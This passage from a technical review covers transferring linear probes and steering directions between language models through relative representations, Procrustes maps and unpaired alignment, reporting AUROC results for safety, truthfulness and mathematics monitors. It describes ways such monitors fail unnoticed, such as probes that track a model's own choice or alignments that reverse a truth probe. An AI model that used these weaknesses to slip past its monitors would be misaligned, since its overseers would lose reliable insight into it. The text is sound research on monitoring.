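Moschella and colleagues relied on the networks' own normalisation to keep the vectors centred. An engineer can also centre them explicitly before computing the cosines, as when fitting an alignment map. Centring removes the effect of an offset, but not the effect of stretching the space more in some directions than in others.

García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Representations*, also divided each centred coordinate by its standard deviation. They proved that the resulting cosines are unchanged by any offset, any reordering of the coordinates and any separate rescaling of each one, but arbitrary rotations no longer preserve the cosines exactly. They argue that this loss is small in high dimensions, because reordering a random vector's coordinates can approximate any rotation of it. But the best reordering differs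 from vector to vector, and a cosine is preserved only if the text and the anchor are reordered in the same way. Their correction also targets the symmetries of common activation functions, whereas the hidden states of many language models can be rotated arbitrarily. It is therefore not an obvious improvement for language models.

A more general correction uses the full covariance matrix Σ, which records how all the coordinates vary together. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, replace the cosine with

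s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

where x and a now stand for the hidden states of the text and the anchor, and μ is the model's average state. If a second model's states are Ax + b for some invertible matrix A, its average is Aμ + b and its covariance is AΣAᵀ. The similarity in the second model is then

(A(x − μ))ᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ A(a − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

The matrix A cancels, so this similarity is the same in any two models of equal width that are related by an invertible linear map. Because it uses Σ⁻¹, it can magnify noise, as a least-squares map does. Engineers reduce this effect by shrinking Σ towards a simpler matrix, but A then cancels only approximately.

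Svendsen and colleagues combined this similarity with learned anchors, each a weighted average of many texts. They moved review classifiers between BERT-style models for five languages. On the French model, classifiers from the other four models scored an F1 of 67–69 with cosines and random anchors, and 92 with the new similarity and learned anchors. A classifier trained on the French model's own raw states scored 94. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from each change, but it suggests that plain cosines miss much of the agreement between the models.

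### One probe for several language models

Bakker and Louizos, whose copied probes failed between Llama and Mistral, ran the largest test of relative representations for monitoring language models. For each text, they join the model's hidden states from all layers into one vector, which has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 entries for Llama-3.1-8B. They measure the angle between this vector and each anchor's vector. In the toy example, the cosines 0.60 and 0.96 correspond to angles of 0.93 and 0.28 radians.

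Joining the layers is mainly convenient, because nobody has to decide which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another. The dot product of two joined vectors is the sum of the dot products at each layer, so layers whose hidden states have large norms count most. Two models whose norms vary differently across layers will therefore produce different angles, even if every layer matches up to rotation and scale. The joined vector did about as well as a single layer chosen with labelled data from the source models. In Bakker and Louizos's experiments, transferred probes scored 0.780 on mathematics with all layers and 0.785 with one layer. On one of the safety datasets, they scored 0.836 with all layers and 0.820 with one.

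They studied three kinds of task:

- In the trivia tasks, the models answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, SciQ (science questions) and MMLU, with two or four options each. The probes for the chosen option and for the correct one both read the state just before the answer. Each dataset supplied 300 anchors.
- In the safety task, each model replied to 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails and 1,000 from Toxic-chat, two collections that contain harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labelled the replies. Probes used 600 anchors per dataset and averaged the angles over all tokens of a reply.
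- In the mathematics task, probes read the average state over the first 128 tokens of a solution and predicted whether the finished solution would be correct. They used 300 anchors.

The trivia and safety experiments used six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Several of these models solved too few mathematics problems to train a probe, so the mathematics experiments used four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B.

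All the labels except the correct trivia option depend on what the monitored model does. A different model chooses different options, writes different replies and makes different mistakes, so training a native probe on it would require new labels. Transferring a probe only requires running the target model once over the anchors, without labels.

When several source models are available, researchers also have to choose which model's probe to use. Bakker and Louizos did this without labels from the target model. They tested each candidate probe on the other source models, for which they had labels, and picked the one with the highest average AUROC. With six models, including the target, this means testing five candidates on four models each.

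The table averages the AUROC within each task. Bakker and Louizos calculate retention relative to a native probe that also reads anchor angles.

| Task | Native probe on hidden states | Native probe on anchor angles | Transferred, average source | Transferred, selected source | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, chosen option | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 99.1% |
| Trivia, correct option | 0.934 | 0.937 | 0.887 | 0.896 | 90.7% |
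| Safety of replies | 0.926 | 0.912 | 0.814 | 0.850 | 85.0% |
| Mathematical correctness | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 | 88.1% |

Within a single model, describing texts by a few hundred angles reduced performance only slightly, and in mathematics it improved performance. Retention is about 82% for safety and 100% for mathematics when the reference is instead an ordinary native probe on hidden states. The near-perfect result for the chosen option is the least surprising, because the model is about to produce that letter and its final states must encode it.

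AUROC understates the loss from transfer for a monitor that can tolerate few false alarms. At a threshold that flags 10% of safe replies, native probes on anchor angles caught 82% of the unsafe BeaverTails replies and transferred probes caught 64%. On Toxic-chat, the figures were 66% and 53%.

The choice of source mattered most on BeaverTails, where selection raised the AUROC from 0.811 to 0.864. A probe moved from Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral scored 0.829, but one moved from Mistral to Llama scored 0.429. Any mismatch between the two models' angles is the same in both directions, so it cannot by itself explain this gap. The Mistral probe probably relied on something that correlated with unsafe replies in Mistral but not in Llama.

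The number of anchors had little effect. Between 100 and 400 anchors, most trivia results changed by less than 0.01, and for correct answers on two-option TruthfulQA the smallest set did best. The order of the anchors matters because each weight belongs to one anchor. Completely shuffling the target's anchors reduced the average transferred AUROC on BeaverTails from 0.812 to 0.524. However, the angles alone contain enough information to recover part of a lost order.

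The source model's mean and standard deviation for each angle are usually also enough to standardise the target's angles. A constant difference in one anchor's angles does not change how a linear probe ranks texts. Small neural network probes were more fragile. Their average AUROC after transfer was 0.577 on BeaverTails and 0.629 on Toxic-chat, but rose to 0.765 and 0.780 when Bakker and Louizos standardised the angles with statistics from the target's own anchors.

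### New model families, datasets and updates

Bakker and Louizos then applied the selected probes to three models outside the original six: OLMo-3-7B, Gemma-3-12B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. For correct trivia answers, the transferred probes scored 0.902, 0.936 and 0.944, at least as high as among the original six. Safety probes were less dependable. On Toxic-chat they scored 0.876 on OLMo, close to the native 0.896, but only 0.726 on Gemma, where a native probe scored 0.869. The BeaverTails results for these models are hard to interpret because a test set of 200 contained only about two to ten unsafe replies.

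Some probes also worked when both the model and the dataset changed. An ordinary probe trained on competition mathematics scored 0.630 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, in the same model. A probe that used anchor angles scored 0.753 in the same model and 0.705 after transfer to another, which was still higher than the ordinary probe's score. On safety data, transferred probes scored 0.796 when trained on Toxic-chat and tested on BeaverTails, but only 0.651 in the reverse direction.

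Updating a model is a milder change than replacing it with a new one. Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests. Ordinary probes trained before the fine-tuning lost 5 to 10 points of AUROC on average, while probes on anchor angles from six joined layers lost at most 4. Joining the layers seems to explain most of this difference, because probes on anchor angles from single layers lost 7 to 13 points on the larger model, more than the ordinary probes did.

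### Signals that are present but do not transfer

On two-option TruthfulQA questions, native probes on anchor angles predicted the correct answer with an AUROC of 0.891, but selected transferred probes reached only 0.731. Much of the loss came from one target, Llama-3.2-3B, where probes from the other five models averaged 0.464. Source selection could not help there because every available probe failed. Transfer was also weak on the other five targets, which averaged about 0.78 without selection.

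Llama-3.2-3B was also the least accurate model on these questions, answering 55.8% correctly. Across all 36 combinations of target model and trivia dataset, transferred probes did better when the target answered more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Transfer from larger Llama models to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model failed similarly, although the smaller model's own probe transferred well to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

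One possible explanation is that the transferred probes partly detect which option the target is about to choose. An accurate model usually chooses the correct option, so training on correct answers favors a probe that detects the choice, and the choice transfers almost perfectly. In a target that is wrong 44% of the time, a probe that detected only the choice would score about 0.56. This cannot fully explain the results. The native probes' score of 0.891 is hard to reach from the choice alone when the models pick the correct option only 69% of the time on average, and the transferred probes scored below 0.56 on Llama-3.2-3B. Whatever else the source probes used did not help on that model.

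Scoring the transferred probes only on questions that the target answers wrongly would test this explanation. High transfer scores on accurate targets cannot rule it out, because those targets make few mistakes. The result matters for oversight because a probe that follows the target's choice would label its wrong answers as correct.

Transferred probes predicted the correctness of GPT-OSS-20B's mathematical solutions with an AUROC of 0.524, barely above guessing. Inaccuracy does not explain this failure. A native probe using the same kind of anchor angles reached 0.787, so the 300 angles contained the information, but the weights learned on other models did not extract it. For example, promising solutions might lie closer to one group of anchors in the source models and to a different group in GPT-OSS. Trivia probes transferred well to the same model, so its internal geometry is not generally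 incompatible with that of the source models.

GPT-OSS was the only model in the mathematics test with a mixture-of-experts architecture, which sends each token through a few of many subnetworks. Bakker and Louizos could not separate the effect of this design from the effects of other differences in architecture and training. GPT-OSS also ran with its medium reasoning setting, so its first 128 tokens may come from a different stage of the solution than those of the other models. That mismatch would make the probe fail even if both models represent correctness in the same way.

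Bakker and Louizos could detect both failures only because they had labels for the target models. They looked for a warning sign that needs no labels but found no reliable one. In the safety task, the agreement between two models' anchor angles had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the AUROC of transferred probes. The target's accuracy was a far better predictor in trivia, but measuring it requires knowing the right answers. If people can no longer judge the target's answers, they can't measure its accuracy or tell when a transferred probe has stopped working.

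## Aligning models without paired texts

Fitted maps and relative representations both require knowing which vectors from two models came from the same text. Unpaired alignment works without this information, using one collection of vectors from each model, computed from different texts. It can rely only on the shape of each collection, such as which clusters it contains and how far apart they are.

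This clue is enough only if the shape is irregular. Suppose each model's vectors form four equal clusters at the corners of a square. Eight maps, four rotations and four reflections, place one square on the other, and the engineer cannot tell which of them sends each topic to the same topic. If one corner instead holds twice as many texts as each of the two smallest, and a neighbouring corner holds three times as many, only one of the eight maps also matches the cluster sizes.

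### Word translation without a dictionary

Conneau, Lample and colleagues used this idea to translate between languages in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017). Their word embeddings, trained separately on each language's Wikipedia, gave each word one fixed vector of 300 numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. Earlier methods had fitted a linear map between two languages from a dictionary of about 5,000 word pairs.

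Conneau and colleagues replaced the dictionary with an adversarial game. A small neural network, the discriminator, receives a vector and estimates the probability P that it is a mapped source vector and not a real target vector. For source vectors x, target vectors y and a map W, the discriminator learns to minimise

L_D = − mean log P(Wx) − mean log(1 − P(y))

while W learns to minimise the same expression with the answers reversed:

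L_W = − mean log(1 − P(Wx)) − mean log P(y)

If the discriminator correctly gives a mapped vector P = 0.9, that vector adds 0.11 to the discriminator's loss and 2.3 to the map's. Training therefore adjusts W to make the vector harder to recognise as mapped. Training alternates between the discriminator and W until the mapped source vectors look like target vectors.

After each turn, a second update keeps W close to a rotation:

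W ← (1 + β)W − β(WWᵀ)W, with β = 0.01

If W stretches a direction by a factor s, the update changes that factor to (1 + β)s − βs³. With β = 0.01, a factor of 1 stays at 1, while 1.1 shrinks to 1.098 and 0.9 grows to 0.902. Keeping the factors close to 1 helps preserve the similarities between words within a language, and Conneau and colleagues found that the update also made training more stable.

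The game alone gives a rough map, partly because the vectors of rare words are unreliable. Conneau and colleagues therefore took frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours after mapping, treated them as a dictionary, and fitted an orthogonal Procrustes map to them. They also corrected for hubs, which are vectors that lie close to a great many others and so turn up as false translations. Their corrected similarity is

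CSLS(Wx, y) = 2 cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y)

where r is a vector's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. A hub with a cosine of 0.75 and an r of 0.7 then loses to a more isolated word with a cosine of 0.70 and an r of 0.5.

The table shows how often the top-ranked translation was correct.

| Translation | Game alone | Game and CSLS | Game, refinement and CSLS | Dictionary and CSLS |
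|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 69.8% | 75.7% | 81.7% | 81.4% |
| English to German | 63.1% | 70.1% | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| English to Russian | 29.1% | 37.2% | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| English to Chinese | 18.5% | 23.4% | 32.5% | 42.7% |

For related languages, the unpaired method matched the one that used a dictionary, but it fell 8 to 10 points short for Russian and Chinese. Accuracy also depended on the training texts. Even with a dictionary, English–Italian accuracy was 44.9% with embeddings trained on web pages and 63.7% with embeddings trained on Wikipedia. Conneau and colleagues attribute most of that difference to the texts.

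### How vec2vec works

Most words have a translation, so two vocabularies contain correct pairs even if nobody has marked them, but two collections of different texts contain none. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this harder problem with a method called vec2vec, which translates sentence embeddings. These are single vectors that specialised models produce for whole texts so that computers can search and compare them. The paper's motivating case is a thief who steals a database of these vectors without the texts or the model that produced them.

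A vec2vec translator consists of small neural networks. An input adapter A₁ converts a vector from the first model into a shared space, a translator T that serves both models processes it there, and an output adapter B₂ converts the result into the second model's coordinates. The second model has its own input adapter A₂, and the first its own output adapter B₁. This gives four functions:

F₁ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₁ and F₂ = B₁ ∘ T ∘ A₂ translate between the models

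R₁ = B₁ ∘ T ∘ A₁ and R₂ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₂ return each vector to its own model

Four kinds of loss train these networks together, and each rules out a different way of going wrong:

- **Adversarial losses** use discriminators, as in word translation. Two of them compare translated vectors with real ones, which prevents output that looks unlike the target model's. Two more work in the shared space and prevent the models from occupying separate regions of it.
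- **The reconstruction loss**, ‖R₁(x) − x‖² and its counterpart for the second model, prevents the adapters from discarding information.
- **The cycle-consistency loss**, ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖² and its counterpart, prevents the translator from merging different texts, because it could not separate them again on the way back.
- **The geometry-preserving loss** compares dot products between pairs of vectors before and after translation, which discourages the translator from rearranging topics.

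The last loss matters because a wrong translation could satisfy all the others. Suppose F₁ sends texts about football to the region for cooking and vice versa, and F₂ swaps them back. If the two regions hold equally many texts, the translated collection looks normal and every round trip ends where it began. But texts about tennis would now lie closer to texts about cooking than to texts about football, so their dot products would differ from those before translation, which the last loss penalizes.

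For one pair of models, Jha and colleagues removed the geometry-preserving loss, the cycle-consistency loss and the shared-space discriminators in turn. The full method matched 91% of texts, and each reduced version matched 0%. However, training often fails even with every loss included, so some of these failures may have been due to chance.

### What the translations get right

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million short passages per model, with no passage in both sets. They took the passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. To test a translator, they translated a text's vector and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 real target vectors belonged to the same text.

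Vectors translated from IBM's Granite embedding model to Google's GTR had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with the correct vectors, and 99% matched the right text. Untranslated vectors had an average cosine similarity of −0.03, and 0% matched the right text. Optimal transport, which searches for the best overall matching between two collections, also matched 0% correctly, although Jha and colleagues made its task easier by giving it vectors of the same texts from both models.

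The optimal transport baseline still reached a cosine of 0.70, so a high cosine is weak evidence of a good translation here. Dar (2025) points out in *mini-vec2vec* that all of a model's embeddings share a large common component, which accounts for 30–70% of a vector's length. After Dar removed it, a linear map between the same two models reached a cosine of only 0.57, an angle of about 55 degrees, but still matched 99% of texts. A translation can therefore identify one text among thousands while missing much of its vector, and the missing part may contain the concept that a probe or steering vector targets.

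Some of the successes required no translation. The models GTE, E5 and Stella all derive from BERT, an older language model, and comparing their untranslated vectors already matched 99–100% of texts. The table shows how three translators between unrelated models performed on other kinds of text.

| Translation | Natural Questions | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% |
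| Granite to GTE | 95% | 95% | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% |

The tweets were an easier test because there were only 800 candidates. Translation to and from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, was much weaker, matching between 0% and 72% of texts.

Jha and colleagues also tested whether translated vectors preserve labels, which comes closer to probing. They compared each translated vector with the target model's embeddings of possible labels and picked the nearest. For the topics of tweets, this worked about as well as using a single model throughout. For medical records, they counted a success if any of the ten nearest disease descriptions was correct. They succeeded 76–100% of the time within a single model and 9–36% of the time after translation between unrelated models, compared with 3–20% for untranslated vectors. The translators had seen very few of these diseases in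 training, so this test resembles transferring a concept direction to unfamiliar material.

Only one experiment aligned models of very different sizes, GTE with 109 million parameters and a Qwen embedding model with 4 billion. Vec2vec matched 92% of texts among 1,024 candidates when translating from GTE to Qwen, with a cosine similarity of 0.50, and 88% in the reverse direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.84. This suggests that a difference in size does not by itself prevent unpaired alignment, but the experiment covered only one pair of models, and training took 20 days on one GPU.

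Training is also unstable. When Jha and colleagues started from 15 random settings, 14 runs reached 80% accuracy for a pair of related models, but only 3 did for an unrelated pair. Their main results come from the best of several starts.

### A linear method that runs in minutes

Dar suspected that a transformation close to a rotation would be enough, without a neural network. The mini-vec2vec method first centres each collection, scales its vectors to length one and groups them into 20 clusters. It then matches the clusters of one model to those of the other by comparing the similarities between clusters within each model.

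A small example shows how this works. In the first model, the clusters for football and tennis have a similarity of 0.8, football and cooking 0.1, and tennis and cooking 0.3. The second model has three unnamed clusters: P and R have a similarity of 0.7, P and Q 0.2, and Q and R 0.1. A candidate matching earns a score by multiplying corresponding similarities and adding the products. Matching football to R, tennis to P and cooking to Q gives

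0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.63

Swapping football and tennis gives a score of 0.61. The correct matching scores better, but a little noise could reverse the ranking. With 20 clusters, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings, so the algorithm can try only a small fraction of them.

Dar therefore repeats the clustering and matching 30 times and uses the matched clusters from every run as anchors. Each text's similarities to all 600 anchors form its relative representation. The algorithm pairs each source text's vector with the average vector of the 50 target texts whose relative representations are most similar, and fits a Procrustes map to these approximate pairs. It then improves the map by repeatedly applying it, finding each vector's new neighbours in the target model, and refitting. Finally, it groups the vectors into 500 clusters and adjusts the map once more.

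| | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | Neural networks and a shared space | One matrix, close to a rotation |
| Training texts | 2 million | About 52,000 |
| Time for one pair | 1–7 days on a GPU | Under 10 minutes on a CPU |
| Texts matched, across 20 translations | 82–100% | 96–100% |

Dar took the vec2vec figures from Jha and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning the method, so the test conditions differ slightly, but the gap in compute is far too large for that to explain. Results barely varied over three runs per pair, except for GTR and GTE, where the algorithm often settled on a poorer map until Dar used 30 clusters instead of 20. It still failed occasionally after that, but even those runs matched about 90% of texts. The success of a near-rotation also fits the idea that these models' embedding spaces differ mainly in orientation.

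### Recognising a failed alignment

The test texts came with correct pairs, so Dar could see that the GTR–GTE maps were poor. Someone who has no pairs needs another way to tell a good map from a bad one.

Conneau and colleagues decided when to stop training by measuring the average similarity between the 10,000 most frequent source words and their supposed translations. This average followed the true accuracy closely enough to be a useful guide. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, had similar success with hidden layers. They trained pairs of identical image classifiers, then searched from 50 starting points for the rotation that gave the greatest overlap between the dense regions of the two networks' states. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the stitched network was 72.8% accurate, compared with 73.5%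 for a Procrustes map fitted to known pairs. For more complex vectors, such as word embeddings, the method often still needed some known pairs.

A good fit can be misleading when the two models are less alike. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) aligned seven image encoders with three text encoders, one of which used features from Qwen3-8B, a model that generates text. Aligning a single image encoder with a single text encoder failed in 68 of 105 runs, and they warn that the quantity the algorithm maximises can be high even when the matches are wrong. They then combined all the image encoders into one space and all the text encoders into another, and none of the 105 cases failed when they aligned the two spaces. This method needed no image-text pairs, but every image encoder had to be run on the same images and every text encoder on the same texts.

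Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, found that unpaired alignment of images and text works better when the two models arrange matching inputs more similarly. Differences in arrangement explain many of the failures, but measuring them requires matching inputs, which are unavailable in the unpaired setting. Yin and colleagues check a map without matching inputs by comparing its matches with those implied by maps between other encoders. This check identified failures on their image–caption data, but it would miss an error that all the maps share.

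### From embeddings to hidden states

Bakker and Louizos studied a related problem using the hidden states of generative language models. They hid the order of the 600 anchors used for their safety probes and tried to recover it using only the angles between anchors. Both models had processed the same anchors, so every anchor had a correct match, unlike in vec2vec's setting.

They first summarised each anchor by the distribution of its angles to the other anchors, and matched anchors with similar summaries. This matched 4.9% of the anchors correctly, whereas random matching would get 0.16% right. They then adjusted the matching to make all the pairwise angles agree as closely as possible, which raised the figure to 20.7%.

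Probes that used the recovered order had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.832 for the true order and 0.548 for a random order. The recovered order kept about 87% of the true order's margin above chance (0.5), though Bakker and Louizos describe the result as keeping more than 90% of the total AUROC. The probes still work with many wrong matches, probably because a wrongly matched anchor often resembles the right one and has similar angles to other texts.

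The averages hide a large difference between related and unrelated models.

| Dataset | Models | Anchors matched | AUROC, recovered order | AUROC, true order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Same family | 20.6% | 0.852 | 0.875 |
| BeaverTails | Different families | 10.3% | 0.789 | 0.784 |
| Toxic-chat | Same family | 46.8% | 0.830 | 0.823 |
| Toxic-chat | Different families | 5.3% | 0.688 | 0.846 |

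Across families, the recovered order was as good as the true one on BeaverTails but much worse on Toxic-chat. All these models were small, so the experiment does not show what happens across a large gap in capability.

The stronger results for sentence embeddings may not carry over to hidden states. Developers train embedding models to place texts with similar meanings close together, which pushes different models to agree on which texts are similar. A language model's hidden states have to help predict the next token, and they change from layer to layer. Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture to networks with the same training objective and kind of data. Their tests also cannot show whether a translated direction would steer a model, because no later layers act on a finished embedding.

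Alignment without paired texts could also reverse concepts such as truthfulness. True and false answers to the same questions cover the same topics, so their activations may form two similar clouds side by side. A map that swapped the clouds would still match topics well, but it would reverse a truth probe's predictions. Detecting the reversal would require labels or paired texts.

Researchers who can run both models don't need to take this risk, because any text they run through both gives them a pair. *VERS* (2026) used ridge maps fitted on shared texts to transfer a steering direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to one with 235 billion. Unpaired methods are useful when someone has stored vectors but neither the texts nor the model that produced them, as with the stolen database. Researchers who want to use a weak model to oversee a strong one choose the weak model themselves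 and can run it on any text they like.

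## Transferring probes

If two models can process the same texts, moving a probe between them takes one alignment map and no new labels. Chen and colleagues used their stitching maps to transfer probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, two small models from one family, and tested the probes on eight binary classification datasets. On average, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. Alpman and Altun ran a much broader test between models from different developers and compared several kinds of probe and map.

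### Thirty pairs of models

Alpman and Altun used six models from four families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo), with 4 to 12 billion parameters each. Each model can be the source for the other five, which gives 30 ordered pairs. For each pair, they ran 600 unlabelled sentences from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset built on Wikipedia, through both models and fitted an orthogonal Procrustes map. They then trained a probe on labelled examples in the source model, mapped it, and applied it to the target model. They used the target's labels only to score the result.

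They concentrated on four tasks:

- In hh-rlhf, which comes from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies, the probe separates harmful prompts from benign ones.
- XSTest contains unsafe prompts and safe prompts with similar wording, such as questions about killing a person and killing a Python process. The probes trained on a different dataset, JailbreakBench.
- In MATH-500, the probe separates hard competition problems from easy ones of similar length. It does not predict whether the model will solve them.
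- In TruthfulQA, the probe separates true answers from false ones.

The table shows the results for mean-difference probes. The AUROC columns cover the 12 pairs among the Qwen and Gemma models, and the last column covers the 18 pairs that involve Llama or OLMo. Retention is a median over pairs, so it differs slightly from the value you would calculate from the AUROC columns.

| Task | Native AUROC | Transferred AUROC | Retention, 12 pairs | Retention, 18 pairs |
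|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| XSTest | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| MATH-500 | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 86.6% |

The losses are small except on TruthfulQA, and they barely grew when Alpman and Altun added two new model families. The probes also detected more than vocabulary. On JailbreakBench, transferred probes scored 0.95, while two classifiers that used only the text scored 0.76.

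A monitor needs a threshold as well as a probe that ranks unsafe prompts above safe ones. When Alpman and Altun set the threshold so that 5% of safe XSTest prompts raised an alarm, transferred probes caught 81% of the unsafe prompts and native probes caught 86%. Setting the threshold this way requires safe prompts like those the monitor will be used on. When Alpman and Altun set it on harmless prompts from another dataset, the false-alarm rate on XSTest rose to 31% for transferred probes and 27% for native ones. Since the rate rose almost as much for native probes, most of the increase is not due to the change of model.

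The same is true of long inputs. On documents of about 4,000 tokens with hidden malicious instructions, probes trained on short prompts scored 0.72–0.76 after transfer, but native probes with the same training scored only 0.77.

### Comparison with relative representations

Alpman and Altun also built the all-layer relative representations of Bakker and Louizos and tested them on the same four tasks and 30 pairs. Procrustes transfer outperformed them by 0.11 AUROC with logistic probes and by 0.19 with mean-difference probes. On XSTest, at a 5% false alarm rate, mean-difference probes detected 81% of unsafe prompts after Procrustes transfer and 41% with relative representations.

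The implementation of relative representations seems sound, since the method worked well within a single model. Part of the gap between it and Procrustes comes from joining layers whose hidden states differ greatly in length. Scaling every layer's hidden states to the same length raised the average for transferred logistic probes from 0.712 to 0.735, still well below Procrustes's 0.820.

The choice of anchors may explain more of it. Both methods used SQuAD sentences here, whereas Bakker and Louizos took their anchors from each task's training data. They found that safety probes transferred worse to a new dataset when its texts lay further from the anchors, and SQuAD's encyclopaedia prose is far from jailbreak prompts. Unsuitable anchors may also harm relative representations more than they harm a fitted map. The comparison therefore shows that Procrustes is better when only neutral text is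 available, but not which method is better with anchors from the task itself.

The ranking varied even with neutral anchors. In an earlier comparison on 12 pairs, which used logistic probes with a fixed penalty, single-layer relative representations scored higher than Procrustes on both TruthfulQA (0.746 vs. 0.733) and MATH-500 (0.777 vs. 0.744).

### Why mean-difference probes transfer better

A probe can correct for the scatter within each group, which the mean difference ignores, by giving less weight to directions along which members of the same group differ a lot. To test how much correction is best, Alpman and Altun used a family of probes with one adjustable setting, γ:

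Σ(γ) = (1 − γ) Σ_W + γ (tr(Σ_W) / d) I

w(γ) = Σ(γ)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Σ_W is the covariance within the groups, d is the width of the model, and tr(Σ_W) / d is the average variance per coordinate. At γ = 1, the probe points in the direction of the mean difference. As γ falls towards 0, the probe divides more and more by the actual variance along each direction, so low-variance directions gain weight. Logistic regression makes a similar correction when its penalty on large weights is weak.

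Suppose the states in each group have a standard deviation of 10 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and the mean difference is (5, 1). Dividing each entry by the variance of its coordinate gives the adjusted probe (0.05, 1), which depends mainly on the second coordinate. If the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, using the adjusted probe instead of the mean difference raises the AUROC in the source model from 0.64 to 0.79.

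Suppose the map carries the first coordinate correctly but sends the second to a direction unrelated to the concept in the target model. The adjusted probe falls to 0.56, because most of its score is now noise. The mean difference stays at 0.64, because the second coordinate hardly affected its score.

Alpman and Altun found the same pattern in real models. Each cell gives the transferred AUROC, then the native one.

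| γ | hh-rlhf | XSTest | TruthfulQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.940 / 0.965 | 0.866 / 0.916 | 0.602 / 0.853 | 0.608 / 0.736 |
| 0.1 | 0.946 / 0.967 | 0.878 / 0.921 | 0.645 / 0.904 | 0.610 / 0.738 |
| 0.5 | 0.964 / 0.974 | 0.898 / 0.937 | 0.739 / 0.929 | 0.614 / 0.750 |
| 0.9 | 0.973 / 0.980 | 0.930 / 0.957 | 0.813 / 0.931 | 0.669 / 0.778 |
| 1 (mean difference) | 0.978 / 0.980 | 0.970 / 0.976 | 0.824 / 0.873 | 0.776 / 0.787 |

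Logistic probes, with the penalty that worked best in the source model, scored 0.978, 0.911, 0.802 and 0.705 after transfer. They tied with the mean difference on hh-rlhf and scored lower than it on the other three tasks.

On TruthfulQA, raising γ from 0.9 to 1 lowers the native AUROC from 0.931 to 0.873 but raises the transferred AUROC only slightly, from 0.813 to 0.824. An engineer who tunes the probe on the source model would therefore choose a setting that transfers slightly worse. Retention rises much more steeply, from roughly 73% to 86%, mostly because the native probe's performance, which is in the denominator, falls.

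To check the explanation, Alpman and Altun took the principal directions of the scatter within each group in the source model and mapped them into the target model. For each direction, they measured how strongly the two models' scores correlated on held-out texts. The scores agreed more on high-variance directions for every model pair and task, and the rank correlation between variance and agreement was typically 0.44 to 0.59.

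Low-variance directions are also hard to estimate. When Alpman and Altun trained two probes on separate halves of the data in the same model, the cosine between the probes was only 0.07–0.18 at γ = 0.3, compared with 0.78–0.97 for the mean difference. Alpman and Altun expected the advantage of the mean difference to shrink with more training examples, which should reduce this noise. It did not shrink reliably on any of the four tasks, and on XSTest it grew. On TruthfulQA at γ = 0.1, going from 30 to 300 training examples raised the native AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered the transferred AUROC from 0.72 to 0.62. The extra examples apparently helped the probe fit details peculiar to the source model.

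More anchors seem to help adjusted probes. With 20,000 anchors instead of 600, the average for transferred logistic probes rose from 0.820 to 0.863, while that for mean-difference probes rose only from 0.882 to 0.891. This may help explain why Sadeghi and Becker, who fitted their maps on 12,800 texts, retained 81–91% with covariance-adjusted probes, even though they tuned the adjustment for native performance in the target. They added λ times the identity matrix to Σ_W, which gives the same family of probes as above, with λ equal to γ / (1 − γ) times the average variance.

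Mean-difference probes do not always outperform logistic probes. In one test, Alpman and Altun trained both kinds on one collection of prompt injections (inputs that try to override a model's instructions) and tested them on another called deepset. After transfer, logistic probes scored 0.835 and mean-difference probes 0.781. On TruthfulQA, the advantage of mean-difference probes was too small to be sure of with only six models.

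### Why a closer fit gives a worse probe

Alpman and Altun compared the Procrustes map with ridge regression, kernel ridge regression (a nonlinear version) and two neural networks, one of which added a correction to the Procrustes map. All four alternatives predicted the hidden states of unseen SQuAD sentences better than the Procrustes map but produced worse probes. The table gives the AUROC of mean-difference probes, averaged over the four tasks. Anchor cosine is the average cosine between predicted and true states, and probe cosine is the cosine between the transferred probe and the target's own mean difference.

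| Map | Anchor cosine, 20,000 anchors | AUROC, 600 anchors | AUROC, 20,000 anchors | Probe cosine, 20,000 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.65 | 0.882 | 0.891 | 0.43 |
| Ridge | 0.80 | 0.867 | 0.870 | 0.09 |
| Kernel ridge | 0.81 | 0.856 | 0.875 | 0.14 |
| Procrustes plus network | 0.77 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.13 |
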